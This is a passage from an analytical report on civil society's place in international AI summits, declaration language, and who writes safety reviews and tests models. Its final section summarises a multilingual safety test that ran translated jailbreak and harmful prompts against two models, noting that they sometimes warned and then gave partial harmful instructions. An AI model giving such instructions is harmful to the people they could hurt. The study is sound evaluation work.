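Distance and money affected who attended even the side event by CCG and GNI, which aimed to bring in the Global South. GNI estimates that about 98 participants came from South Asia, 71 from North America, 56 from Africa, 21 from Latin America, and 15 from Southeast and East Asia combined. Without the 52 supported places, the last three figures would probably have been lower.

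Amnesty International said in *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) that strong engagement on rights by civil society and affected communities was "woefully absent from the start". This is too harsh about who was in Delhi that week, but it is close to what Hickok and colleagues found from the inside about who influenced the summit's decisions. They describe a "participation paradox", in which hosts increasingly invite civil society to speak but still exclude it from setting the agenda and making decisions.

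### Go inside, stay away or meet elsewhere

A month before New Delhi, AI Now put the choice to other campaigners bluntly: "Should we even engage?"

The argument for attending is that critics can confront powerful people who would otherwise hear mostly from each other. *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, a commentary in Deccan Herald, argues that the exclusive first summit, at Bletchley, brought AI's advocates "face-to-face with their critics" and came closest to concrete government commitments with real requirements for companies.

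Critics can also use a summit to change what people talk about. AI Now notes that Bletchley's emphasis on future dangers provoked a heated debate about harms that already exist. By the Seoul summit, Cantwell-Corn, whose organisation had helped to coordinate the open letter, said the main positive was that the discussion had widened to include more known harms. It's hard to say who deserves the credit, because critics inside and outside Bletchley were making the same point at the same time.

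Civil society groups that would rather stay away fear that attending will make a weak process look legitimate. Hosts do use attendance this way. After Bletchley, the UK government told Parliament that "an unprecedented range of attendees" had agreed the summit's results, although civil society wasn't a party to the testing plan. The Citizens, a campaign group, raised a more basic objection in its *AI Summit Press Release* (2023), that technology companies should not get to report to world leaders on their own voluntary commitments because "this is not how regulation works".

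AI Now also argues that campaigns against AI companies are strongest at the national level, or at the local level for data centres, and that a week at a summit takes staff away from that work. It worries that voluntary promises create an illusion of progress while companies carry on as before. Amnesty signed the 2023 letter asking for an equal seat, but by 2026 it had dismissed the summits as "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at advancing binding protections for human rights.

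The effect of a boycott would depend on the summit. Bletchley had a short guest list, so a public refusal by the few invited critics would have made news and embarrassed a host that wanted to show a broad range of guests. At New Delhi, hardly anyone would have noticed fifty missing people. Staying away also hurts some groups more than others. Amnesty can get a minister's attention without a summit, but a small organisation in Lusaka or La Paz may have few other chances to meet officials from dozens of countries.

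Many organisations hold their own meetings instead of, or as well as, attending the summits. The coordinators of the open letter were due to speak at the AI and Society Forum in London the day before the Bletchley summit. For New Delhi, AI Now worked with Aapti Institute and The Maybe on a series of conversations about the summit's themes. AI Now Institute's *Introducing the Series* includes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, among its contributors. The organisers of such projects can choose their own questions, speakers, venues and times.

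Parallel meetings can include officials. IT for Change, an Indian non-profit, and the Australian government co-organised a discussion on digital public infrastructure during the summit week. The day before their larger event, CCG and GNI brought together about 300 academics and civil society participants without governments or companies, partly to prepare for the summit. GNI says the conversations there were largely missing from the main proceedings. Alanoca and Okolo think such gatherings are becoming more established places for people who work on AI ethics and safety.

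Even a good discussion at a side event may have no effect on the summit's declaration. A host can accredit the event and count it as participation without changing its own agenda. Priya Vora, who runs the development organisation Digital Impact Alliance, told Davison that the week in Delhi had "kind of reinforced some of those silos".

Funding is also a difficulty. The sponsors of the 17 February event included Google, Amazon, foundations and other non-profits. There's no sign that the companies controlled its programme, but a group that refuses corporate money on principle would find an event of that size harder to pay for.

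Organisations can change their approach over time. AI Now signed the open letter, went to Bletchley anyway and later helped produce an alternative to the official discussion at New Delhi. For a small group that can do only one, joining preparatory working groups looks more useful than attending the summit itself. CCG's most concrete claim to influence comes from its work in the expert groups, but this is a single self-reported case. CCG also had a year, a powerful partner and a local base, so a group elsewhere can't assume it would get the same result.

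### What groups want from Geneva

On 6 May 2026, GNI and CCG held an online workshop with the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, which is helping to organise the 2027 summit. More than 65 people took part, in groups covering five regions. They had planned to meet at the RightsCon digital rights conference in Zambia, but the plan fell through.

Civil society groups' most consistent request was for money to attend, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). Participants from the Global South called paid travel and help with visas a prerequisite for taking part. Groups that work directly with people affected by AI rarely have budgets for trips to Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities. They need both kinds of help, because paid travel is no use to someone who is refused a visa.

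They had other requests that would cost less:

- remote participation that works across time zones
- documents and main sessions in languages other than English
- workshops and open working groups in place of some panels
- consultations at conferences that people in Africa, Asia and Latin America already attend

Alanoca and Okolo also asked for dates that people from different regions can manage.

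The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society, makes a more ambitious request in *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit*. It wants civil society to have a seat on panels and in the negotiations where governments draft the official outcomes.

The Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* describes how civil society could contribute to both the agenda and the text of a summit through working groups, steering committees or expert advisory groups. The host would publish a calendar of consultations and the written submissions it received. It would then explain how the submissions had affected its final decisions, so that contributors would know whether anyone had read them.

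Governments have a serious objection to giving civil society groups a say in summit texts. Voters can remove a government, but nobody elected the Partnership on AI or CCG, and agreement among ninety countries is difficult enough without more participants. This is a strong argument against giving these groups a veto, but a much weaker one against letting them propose wording that governments can reject. Companies are also unelected, yet they had a central part in the testing plan at Bletchley.

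GNI points to precedents from internet governance. At the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting, an advisory group drawn from governments, companies and civil society helps plan the programme. The forum doesn't negotiate declarations, so it's a better model for setting an agenda than for writing a text. NETmundial, a conference Brazil hosted in 2014, is a better model for writing one, because governments, companies, academics and civil society worked together on its closing statement.

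The Swiss officials told the workshop that the format and scope were still open and that they wanted people and companies from the Global South to be heard. This was encouraging for attendance and speaking, but the officials did not promise these groups a role in drafting.

A modest first step would be to publish the draft declaration for written comments, early enough for officials to use them. For New Delhi, officials would have had to start much earlier, since the wording was nearly final eleven days before the declaration appeared. Governments would also lose some privacy and may find it harder to compromise on a sentence once campaigners at home have seen it.

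## Whose risks the summits address

Campaigners who ask to help with drafting want a say in which dangers governments write about. Governments' views on this have changed considerably since the Bletchley summit, where they warned of catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. Just over two years later, in New Delhi, they signed a text that doesn't contain the word "risk".

### What the signatories called a problem

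The table below compares how each summit's main text treats eight subjects. "Problem" means that the signatories described the subject as a risk, a gap or a burden, or as something to avoid or reduce. "Topic" means that they raised it, or something close to it, only as a goal or a matter for study. A dash means neither. General phrases such as "the broad range of risks" and bare adjectives such as "safe" and "secure" don't count.

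The wording of the Bletchley Declaration and the leaders' text from Seoul, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), comes from the UK government's versions. The wording of the Paris statement comes from the site of the Prime Minister of Canada, and that of the final New Delhi text comes from India's Ministry of External Affairs.

| Subject | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
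|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe misuse | Problem (cybersecurity, biotechnology) | – | – | Topic ("security aspects") |
| Loss of control | Problem ("issues of control") | – | – | – |
| Discrimination | Problem ("bias mitigation") | Topic (diversity, human rights) | Topic (gender equality, human rights) | – |
| Surveillance | Topic (privacy) | Topic (privacy) | – | – |
| Labour | Problem (risks in "employment") | – | Topic (job market, working conditions) | Topic (reskilling) |
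| Concentration of power | – | – | Problem ("market concentration") | Topic ("democratizing AI resources") |
| Energy use | – | Topic (environmental sustainability) | Problem ("energy impact") | Problem ("growing demands") |
| Lack of access to AI | Problem ("digital divide") | Problem ("digital divides") | Problem ("digital divides") | Problem ("structural barriers") |

Some cells are judgement calls. For example, the Bletchley signatories listed employment among the areas of daily life where AI poses significant risks but didn't explain those risks, so a stricter reader would classify employment as a topic rather than a risk.

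On this reading, governments named five of the eight subjects as problems at Bletchley, one at Seoul, three at Paris and two at New Delhi. Bletchley's high count is surprising, given its reputation for narrowness. Its signatories described a list of issues including human rights, fairness and privacy as "critically important".

But nearly all the work they planned concerned frontier AI: a shared understanding of its risks, national policies and tests to deal with them, and a research network on its safety. On bias and human rights, they mostly welcomed other forums' work. So the critics were right about Bletchley's work plan, though a little unfair about its wording.

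The Seoul column understates the range of risks the summit addressed. Ministers met the day after the leaders and agreed, according to the text published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, that it was "imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks", including risks from both current and frontier systems.

Lack of access to AI is the only subject that governments treated as a problem at all four summits. Many governments in the Global South fear being left without AI at least as much as they fear its misuse, and the hosts have always acknowledged this on paper. Surveillance never appears as a problem, likely because governments write the declarations and are also major users of surveillance technology.

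### From safety to action to impact

According to the UK government's summary as chair, Britain convened the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. This put the leading developers and the researchers who study dangerous capabilities at the centre of the agenda. The declaration mentioned workers and people whom an algorithm had wrongly refused a service, but the summit set up no programme of work for them.

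At the Seoul summit, leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals". This put the concerns of governments that cared mainly about economic growth on the agenda. Safety lost little in practice, because the leaders also backed the new AI safety institutes, and sixteen companies made commitments on frontier models at the summit.

The Paris summit was a sharper break from earlier summits. The signatories backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, welcomed another on its energy use, and announced a platform for public interest AI. The statement covered subjects that concern trade unions, environmental groups and supporters of open models.

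The governments' summit statement did not necessarily include what civil society had demanded. Homo Digitalis' *We sign a common CSO statement for the AI Summit* reports that, before the summit, more than 100 civil society organisations called for governments and companies to phase out fossil fuels and keep computing "within limits". In their own statement, governments instead promised to share knowledge that would "foster investments for sustainable AI systems". Such investments could make each computation cleaner while total energy use keeps rising.

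People worried about frontier AI lost the most at Paris. The signatories commended Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. But they promised to keep addressing only one specific risk, the risk to information integrity, meaning the spread of false or manipulated content.

The New Delhi summit shifted the agenda towards access, skills and economic use. This benefited governments that wanted cheaper computing power and companies looking for customers. Coverage of labour narrowed from working conditions and "social dialogue" (talks between employers, unions and governments) to training people for new jobs. The New Delhi text also left out human rights, which governments had affirmed in each of the three earlier texts.

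The word "risk", including "risks" and "risk-based", occurs 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, four times in the Seoul leaders' text, once in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi declaration. The Bletchley text is the longest, but the difference in length is far too small to explain the drop. "Safety", "harm" and "frontier" are also missing from the New Delhi text. They were already missing from the draft that the Council of the European Union circulated before the summit, so negotiators did not remove them at the last minute.

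This record suggests that attention to frontier risks is not the main obstacle to addressing present harms. After governments stopped writing about misuse and loss of control, jobs, energy and competition moved up the agenda at Paris, but discrimination and surveillance did not. By New Delhi, governments had dropped most of the language about present harms as well.

In *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) describe the move from safety to action to impact as a dilution. This is interesting because AI Now had been a prominent critic of the safety agenda. A month before the summit, they wrote that India's work on "democratizing" AI could challenge the few large companies that control computing power and data, or could settle for giving more people access to those companies' products.

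The final text is closer to the second outcome. Its signatories took note of a voluntary charter on access to AI resources but did not address who owns them. That must have disappointed the many people who, according to Fortune, hoped the summit would help stop a handful of American and Chinese companies from capturing most of the benefits.

### Counting words in the New Delhi programme

Gupta did "a rough keyword analysis" of the New Delhi programme. He reports that words such as "innovation", "growth", "efficiency", "productivity", "scale" and "infrastructure" saturated the agenda. "Human rights", "accountability", "exclusion", "surveillance", "bias", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly absent from the titles of high-level plenary sessions.

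A count of session titles can show which topics organisers chose to advertise. People use titles to decide which sessions to attend, so a host that wanted ministers to discuss caste discrimination would probably put it in at least one title.

But Gupta gives no counts. He also looked for the growth words across the whole agenda but reports on the rights words only for the plenary titles. Almost any common word could appear somewhere in a programme of 793 events, while a few plenary titles will lack most words, including some of the growth ones. A fair comparison would require searching the same titles for both lists and publishing the totals.

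Even a careful count of sessions couldn't establish what people said in them. A session on "infrastructure" might have been about the water that data centres use, and one on "inclusion" might have been about caste. Speakers at a session on "accountability" might have spent it promoting their own products.

The count of "risk" in the declarations has some of the same weaknesses, since a government can be concerned about a danger without using the word. It is still better evidence, because declarations are short, officials review them line by line, and anyone can repeat the count with the same word and texts.

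IHRB's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from a think tank on business and human rights, supports Gupta's general impression. Published after the event, it describes several issues as "marginal or absent" from more than 500 sessions. These included job losses, biased algorithms, exclusion from welfare, poor conditions for data workers and the effects of data centres on health and the environment. Although the commentary and Gupta's article give different numbers of sessions and both come from organisations that campaign on rights, they are separate readings of the programme that reach similar conclusions.

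### The case for concentrating on frontier AI

Leaders and ministers have little time at a summit, so hosts have to leave most subjects off the agenda. Governments already deal with discrimination, privacy and working conditions in parliaments, courts and specialised UN agencies. No older group of states focuses on the most capable AI systems, so if the summits dropped that subject, political leaders would have no regular meeting devoted to it.

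The risks also cross borders in a way that makes national law a weak defence. If criminals use an American model to attack hospital computers in Zambia, Zambia's parliament cannot change the model by passing a law. But if a Zambian ministry buys faulty software to detect welfare fraud, the ministry can switch it off and a Zambian court can order it to. The Bletchley Declaration makes the same argument in general terms when it says that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature".

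Frontier safety therefore matters to countries that build no frontier models. The Seoul leaders recognised that "all states will be affected by the benefits and risks of AI". A poorer country may be hit harder, since it probably has fewer specialists to restore its computer systems or contain an outbreak of disease. On this view, a summit on frontier AI gives such a country something it can't provide for itself.

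Some writers in the Global South want more discussion of extreme risks. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), writing from Asia in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, say that policymakers there are struggling simply to keep pace with foreign technology, and that the region has therefore "barely moved the needle" on discussing catastrophic and existential risk. They treat this as a gap to fill rather than a sign that Asians have more sensible priorities.

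This is a good argument for having a forum on frontier AI, but it does little to justify how governments ran theirs. If Zambia would suffer from a badly tested model, it has a reason to want some influence over the testing, yet no Global South country was part of the testing plan that governments and companies agreed at Bletchley.

### Harms that researchers have already documented

Critics object that governments spent scarce summit time on possible future harms while people were already being harmed. Amnesty International's statement at the close of the New Delhi summit includes an example from India. In 2024, the organisation documented how an automated system in the state of Telangana excluded thousands of people from social protection, including help with food, income and housing. In 2021, it had investigated facial recognition in Hyderabad, the state's capital.

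Erika Guevara Rosas, a senior director at Amnesty, said the summit had "papered over" human rights concerns about technology in India. In her view, AI systems there were powering "a state-led agenda of authoritarian practices". She also thought the summit's emphasis on sovereignty, innovation and "democratisation" encouraged a race for power and economic growth at all costs. Amnesty wants states to ban technologies that are incompatible with human rights and to give the public a real part in deciding how governments and companies use AI.

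The host's control of the agenda is a more likely reason for Amnesty's complaint about New Delhi than time spent on frontier risks, which the declaration hardly mentioned. Few governments would invite ninety others to examine the host's own police cameras and welfare software. Even if a future host gave the whole summit to "present harms", it could choose the ones for which companies or other governments are responsible.

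It's also uncertain how much the people of Telangana would gain from a sentence in a declaration. Gupta, who shares many of Amnesty's concerns, gives a discouraging precedent. As host of the G20 in 2023, India secured a framework for digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments) that included commitments on human rights and transparency. Around the same time, it enacted a data protection law that, he says, lets the government exempt public bodies and weakens the public's right to information. A sentence might still give lawyers and journalists something to quote, but this precedent suggests it would do little more.

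Deshmukh and colleagues criticise Bletchley and Seoul more directly, arguing that the formal undertakings there addressed "a narrow band of future-looking risks" and dealt much less with labour, competition and children's safety online. They also describe what AI takes from the Global South, where workers label data and moderate content, mines supply critical minerals, and data centres use land, energy and water that are already scarce.

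These examples weaken the argument from borders. If the Kenyan government raised labor standards for people who label data for a foreign company, the company could move the contract to another country. That problem needs international cooperation about as much as a cyberattack does. Crossing borders is therefore a reason to discuss a harm at a summit, but it isn't a reason to prioritize frontier AI over the supply chain that produces it.

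Some Global South organisations have turned this complaint into a principle. Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission to the UN, asks states to recognise "common but differentiated responsibilities". The phrase comes from environmental diplomacy and means that all countries share a duty to act, but those that contributed more to the problem and have more money should do more. The forum's reason is that the South has borne a disproportionate share of the long-term costs of "extractivism" in the digital economy. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, written after the first UN Dialogue, likewise describes a pronounced gap between North and South in who gets AI's benefits and who suffers its harms.

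Deshmukh and colleagues themselves warn that talk of "the South's" risks has limits. India exports software platforms to other developing countries, while Rwanda, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates present themselves to investors in different ways. Many governments advertise their populations as a source of growth for AI companies. Within the same country, a minister who wants a data centre and a farmer who needs the water it would use face opposite risks, so inviting the minister to a summit doesn't bring in the farmer's concerns.

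The two sides of this dispute may want some of the same tools. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asks governments to agree on "AI red lines", or uses of AI that they consider unacceptable because of the danger to human rights, democracy and society. Such a list could prohibit both mass facial recognition and the release of a model that helps people make biological weapons. Negotiators would still argue over what to include, but they wouldn't first have to decide whether present or future harms matter more.

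The case for addressing present harms seems strongest as an argument about who takes part in the summits. People who have lost a benefit because of an AI system or worked as content moderators know things about AI that ministers and company executives don't, and the summits have rarely let them speak to decision-makers. The case is weaker as a reason to drop frontier AI from the agenda, because nothing in the record suggests that doing so would help these people.

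### What people told the United Nations

Much of this dispute rests on the claim, often made by critics, that safety is a preoccupation of rich countries and that poorer ones want access and skills. The UN collected some evidence on this in 2026, but not quite enough to settle it.

From January to June, the organisers of the UN Global Dialogue consulted governments, companies, academics, technical experts and civil society in regional, thematic and online meetings, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, carried by the South African news site IT-Online, summarises the results. Governments were the only group to give top priority to capacity-building, which means help with skills, computing power and institutions, while most other groups put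 safety first.

Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, as did AI's social, economic and cultural effects. In more than 500 submissions, respondents asked for the process to continue after July.

The completed questionnaire from the OECD (2026) shows that respondents chose up to four priority themes from a list in the General Assembly's resolution, so "first" probably means that more respondents in a group chose that theme than any other. A respondent could choose both safety and capacity-building. The press release gives no percentages, so the two themes may have been close in every group.

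The safety option, "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI", covered much more than frontier risk. It would suit someone worried about biological weapons or about a faulty medical chatbot. Human rights, transparency and social effects were separate options, so people worried about present harms could spread their choices over several themes. Safety could therefore have finished first even if more respondents cared about at least one of those other subjects.

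A government that ticks capacity-building may consider safety just as important. The question was about themes for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity", and a small ministry might reasonably choose the one where the UN could give it something useful. Bąk and colleagues argue that capacity-building is the foundation of governance, because a country needs trained regulators, auditors and judges, and tests in its own languages, before it can control AI. For a regulator who can't evaluate a frontier model, one of their examples, training is a safety measure.

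Respondents also chose themselves. An organisation had to hear about the consultation, have staff with time to write and believe that the UN would read the result. Groups that already work on AI governance were more likely than a union of delivery drivers to meet all three conditions, so even 1,500 submissions can't show what the public in any country thinks.

The results still count against the crude version of the claim, that only rich countries care about safety. The UN reported a division between governments and everyone else, and the submissions came from all its regional groups. Most of the non-government groups put safety at the top, which would be a little odd if nobody outside wealthy capitals cared about it.

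The difference in priorities between governments and other respondents may still reflect where they came from. Most UN members are developing countries, so the governments that answered, which put capacity-building first, may have been mostly poorer ones. The non-government respondents who preferred safety may have come largely from Europe and North America. The press release doesn't break down any group's answers by region, so this remains possible.

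The website for the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* has a page for all the written submissions, which a researcher could sort by country and type of respondent. The most useful comparison would be between civil society groups in poorer countries and their governments. If those groups chose safety while their ministries chose capacity-building, a summit that invited only the ministries would give a misleading picture of what people in the Global South want.

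## Who writes the scientific evidence and tests the models

Few ministers can judge for themselves whether a chatbot could help someone grow a dangerous virus, or would miss an emergency that a pregnant woman describes in a language it barely handles. They depend on experts for both. Experts mostly study what their sponsors pay for, in languages they can read, so a forum's view of AI's risks depends partly on who the experts are.

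Two groups of scientists write the main international reviews of AI risks. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, and the other is a panel of 40 experts at the United Nations. Government institutes from nine countries and the EU test models together. Researchers in the Global South started their own network in February 2026.

### The International AI Safety Report

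The governments at Bletchley wanted a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and how it might go wrong. Britain commissioned the report, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, houses its secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Staff at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, share the work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

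Governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN take part through an advisory panel, to which each nominates one person. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025 describes the countries on the panel as "the 30 nations that were invited to the UK AI Safety Summit". Ministers would not give Parliament the invitation list, and this is the closest thing to it. The 30 include Mexico, which neither signed at Bletchley nor appears among the attendees, so it was apparently invited but didn't come. South Africa isn't one of the 30, which suggests that Britain never invited it.

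A guest list from 2023 therefore still determines which governments advise on the evidence. More than sixty other countries signed the New Delhi declaration, but almost none of them has an advisory seat.

At least 15 of the 28 countries that had named an adviser by July 2025 chose someone from a ministry or public agency. This count leaves out South Korea, whose entry repeats the Nigerian nominee's job title, apparently by mistake. Kenya chose a deputy director from its ICT ministry, and the United States chose a lawyer from the Department of Commerce. Brazil, Chile, China and India nominated professors, and Japan nominated Sony's chief technology officer.

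None of these advisers writes the report. Outside specialists read early drafts, and the writers then send a combined draft to the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio has final responsibility. Under principles published by the UK government (2024), contributors should try to reach consensus, and the report can note any remaining dissent.

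This arrangement limits what governments can do to the text, because a nominee to Bengio's panel can only propose a change. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) compares the report with the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but governments have more control over that panel's summaries for policymakers, which they approve line by line.

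The writers therefore matter more, and they come from a much narrower set of places. The 2026 edition names 33 of them besides Bengio. None lists an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Nearly all work in Europe or North America. The clearest exception is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation. These affiliations don't show where the writers grew up or which languages they speak.

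The reviewers are more varied. They include the African Centre for Technology Studies, the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, and the African companies Qhala and Digital Umuganda, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The 30 reviewers listed under "civil society" include India's software industry association but no trade union.

The United States had a nominee in July 2025 but is missing from the 2026 edition. Bengio said American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final one. Their reason is unclear. The science doesn't depend on US backing, but it's awkward that the country where most leading developers work has stopped endorsing the main review of what their models can do.

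Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had addressed. Its eight risk chapters range from criminal uses and biological weapons to labour markets and human autonomy, and none is devoted to a region or to language. The 2026 edition does report, among its key developments, that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the rate probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

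In one of the forewords, Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, wrote that for the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and "institutional readiness". The writers adopted a narrower idea of safety. They say they limited the scope after extensive consultation, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the new UN panel.

### The UN Scientific Panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. The panel reports every year to the UN Global Dialogue and can publish shorter briefs in between. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

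According to the United Nations, an open call that ran for about five weeks drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 people to the Assembly, 19 women and 21 men. The selection rules put expertise first, but they also required a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes, a mix of developed and developing countries, and "due consideration" of governments' nominations. They allowed no more than two members of the same nationality.

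Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. At their first meeting, in March 2026, they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. UN staff support the panel but do not review or approve its findings.

Such appointments often pass without a vote, but the United States asked for one, and on 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states recorded no vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

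The speeches in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) show that the opponents had different complaints. The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Two of the panel's 40 experts are American, so she was objecting to the institution rather than its membership. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian member, whose links with a state-owned bank it considered a possible conflict of interest.

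The panel's supporters also wanted different things from it. Britain asked the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules. China wanted them to make capacity-building a "core issue". A panel that followed China's advice would spend more time on what poorer countries lack, and perhaps less on what the strongest models can do.

The panel's first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), appeared in July, only about four months after the panel first met. The members describe it as a "broad consensus" that nobody has to endorse in every detail. It covers many of the same topics as Bengio's other report, including cyberattacks and the lack of reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It also covers children's rights, the environment and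 the erosion of languages and cultures.

The paper presents inequality between countries as a finding in its own right. It cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. It also concludes that most countries, "including many advanced economies", lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Most UN members therefore depend on systems they can't build, inspect or fully adapt to local needs.

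### Comparing the two groups

The table below counts the countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 safety report and the countries under which the UN lists its 40 panel members. It uses the same UN statistical regions as the earlier table of summit signatories and leaves out the EU, OECD and UN nominees.

| Region | UN member states | Safety report's advisory panel | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
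| Africa | 54 (28%) | 3 (10%) | 8 (20%) |
| Asia | 47 (24%) | 11 (38%) | 12 (30%) |
| Europe | 43 (22%) | 9 (31%) | 12 (30%) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 (17%) | 3 (10%) | 4 (10%) |
| Northern America | 2 (1%) | 1 (3%) | 3 (8%) |
| Oceania | 14 (7%) | 2 (7%) | 1 (3%) |
| **Total** | **193** | **29** | **40** |

Africa's share is twice as large on the UN Panel as in the safety report, but Latin America and the Caribbean's share is no larger. By the World Bank's income groups, lower- and middle-income countries in the Global South account for 17 of the UN Panel's 40 members (43%) and 10 of the safety report's 29 countries (34%).

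The UN Panel's regional balance can be judged against each region's share of member states or of world population. Africa has over a quarter of the UN's member states but just under a fifth of the world's people, so its eight seats look too few by member states and about right by population. Asia has well over half of the world's people but 30% of the seats. The limit of two members per nationality makes Asia's shortfall hard to avoid, because it applies equally to large countries such as China and small ones such as Latvia.

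The table understates the difference in influence, because the UN Panel's 40 members do the writing themselves. They are more fairly compared with the safety report's 33 writers, none of whom named an African institution. But the table also exaggerates how much expertise the Panel draws from inside poorer countries. Hoda Heidari, listed under Iran, works at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Adji Bousso Dieng, from Senegal, is at Princeton, and Rita Orji, from Nigeria, is at Dalhousie University in Canada.

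Several people besides Bengio work on both reviews. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras was India's nominee to the safety report and sits on the UN Panel. Two of the safety report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are also on the UN Panel. Amandeep Gill, the UN's nominee to the safety report, coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat. This overlap should help the two groups divide the work, but it also makes them less useful as checks on each other. Both reviews even use the same phrase, "evidence dilemma", to describe the policymaker's problem.

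The UN Panel may write about inequality partly because more of its members come from the Global South, but the mandate and the chair's choice of scope probably matter at least as much as the members' nationalities. The safety report covered bias and privacy in its 2025 edition and dropped them in 2026, even though the nominating countries had barely changed.

### The institutes that test models

Both groups mainly review other people's research. The network of AI safety institutes can produce new evidence, because its members test models themselves.

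The network began at the Seoul summit, where ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent on AI safety science. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya, which hadn't signed the Seoul statement, is still the only member from Africa or the Global South. In their November 2024 mission statement, published by the American standards agency NIST, the members recognised "the importance of cultural and linguistic diversity".

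In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* calls this a "re-focus" and names Britain as the network's coordinator. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published after a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, listed the same ten members as before and announced their first joint guidance for outside evaluators.

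The United States has stayed in this network while opposing the UN Panel and withholding its support from the safety report. NIST (2026) is open about the attraction, saying that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American member, will "advocate for U.S. interests" there and that the consensus that emerged in December reflected many of the center's efforts. One capable agency can more easily influence a group of ten that writes testing methods than an assembly of 193.

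The network's most relevant work for the Global South is a joint test of whether models' safeguards hold up in different languages. Institutes from eight countries and the EU ran the test under Singapore's leadership (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). The United States did not take part.

The institutes started with 699 English prompts from public test sets. Some were requests for help with violent crime, non-violent crime, copyright violations or breaches of privacy. Others were "jailbreaks", which use tricks to make a model ignore its instructions. A few were innocent requests that resembled harmful ones. They translated the prompts into nine languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay, which produced more than 6,000 new prompts.

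Singapore's institute gave the prompts to two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model and people fluent in each language then judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning relevant and unlikely to enable harm. When they disagreed, the human judgment counted.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks and strongest at protecting intellectual property. Mandarin Chinese and Japanese also lagged behind English, so the gap was not limited to languages with little training data.

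The annotators found problems that a single score would not show. In Kiswahili, Telugu, Malay, Cantonese and Mandarin, a model sometimes opened with a warning and then gave some of the harmful instructions. Nonsense and invented facts were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. Politeness also complicated the scoring, since speakers of Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi tend to avoid blunt refusals.

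Vij and colleagues call these findings indicative, which seems right. They report one run per language, relied on few annotators and kept some English names in the translated prompts. They did not say which model produced which results. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. The study better supports two lessons about method, that literal translation isn't good enough and that a model can't yet replace human judges on subtle cases.

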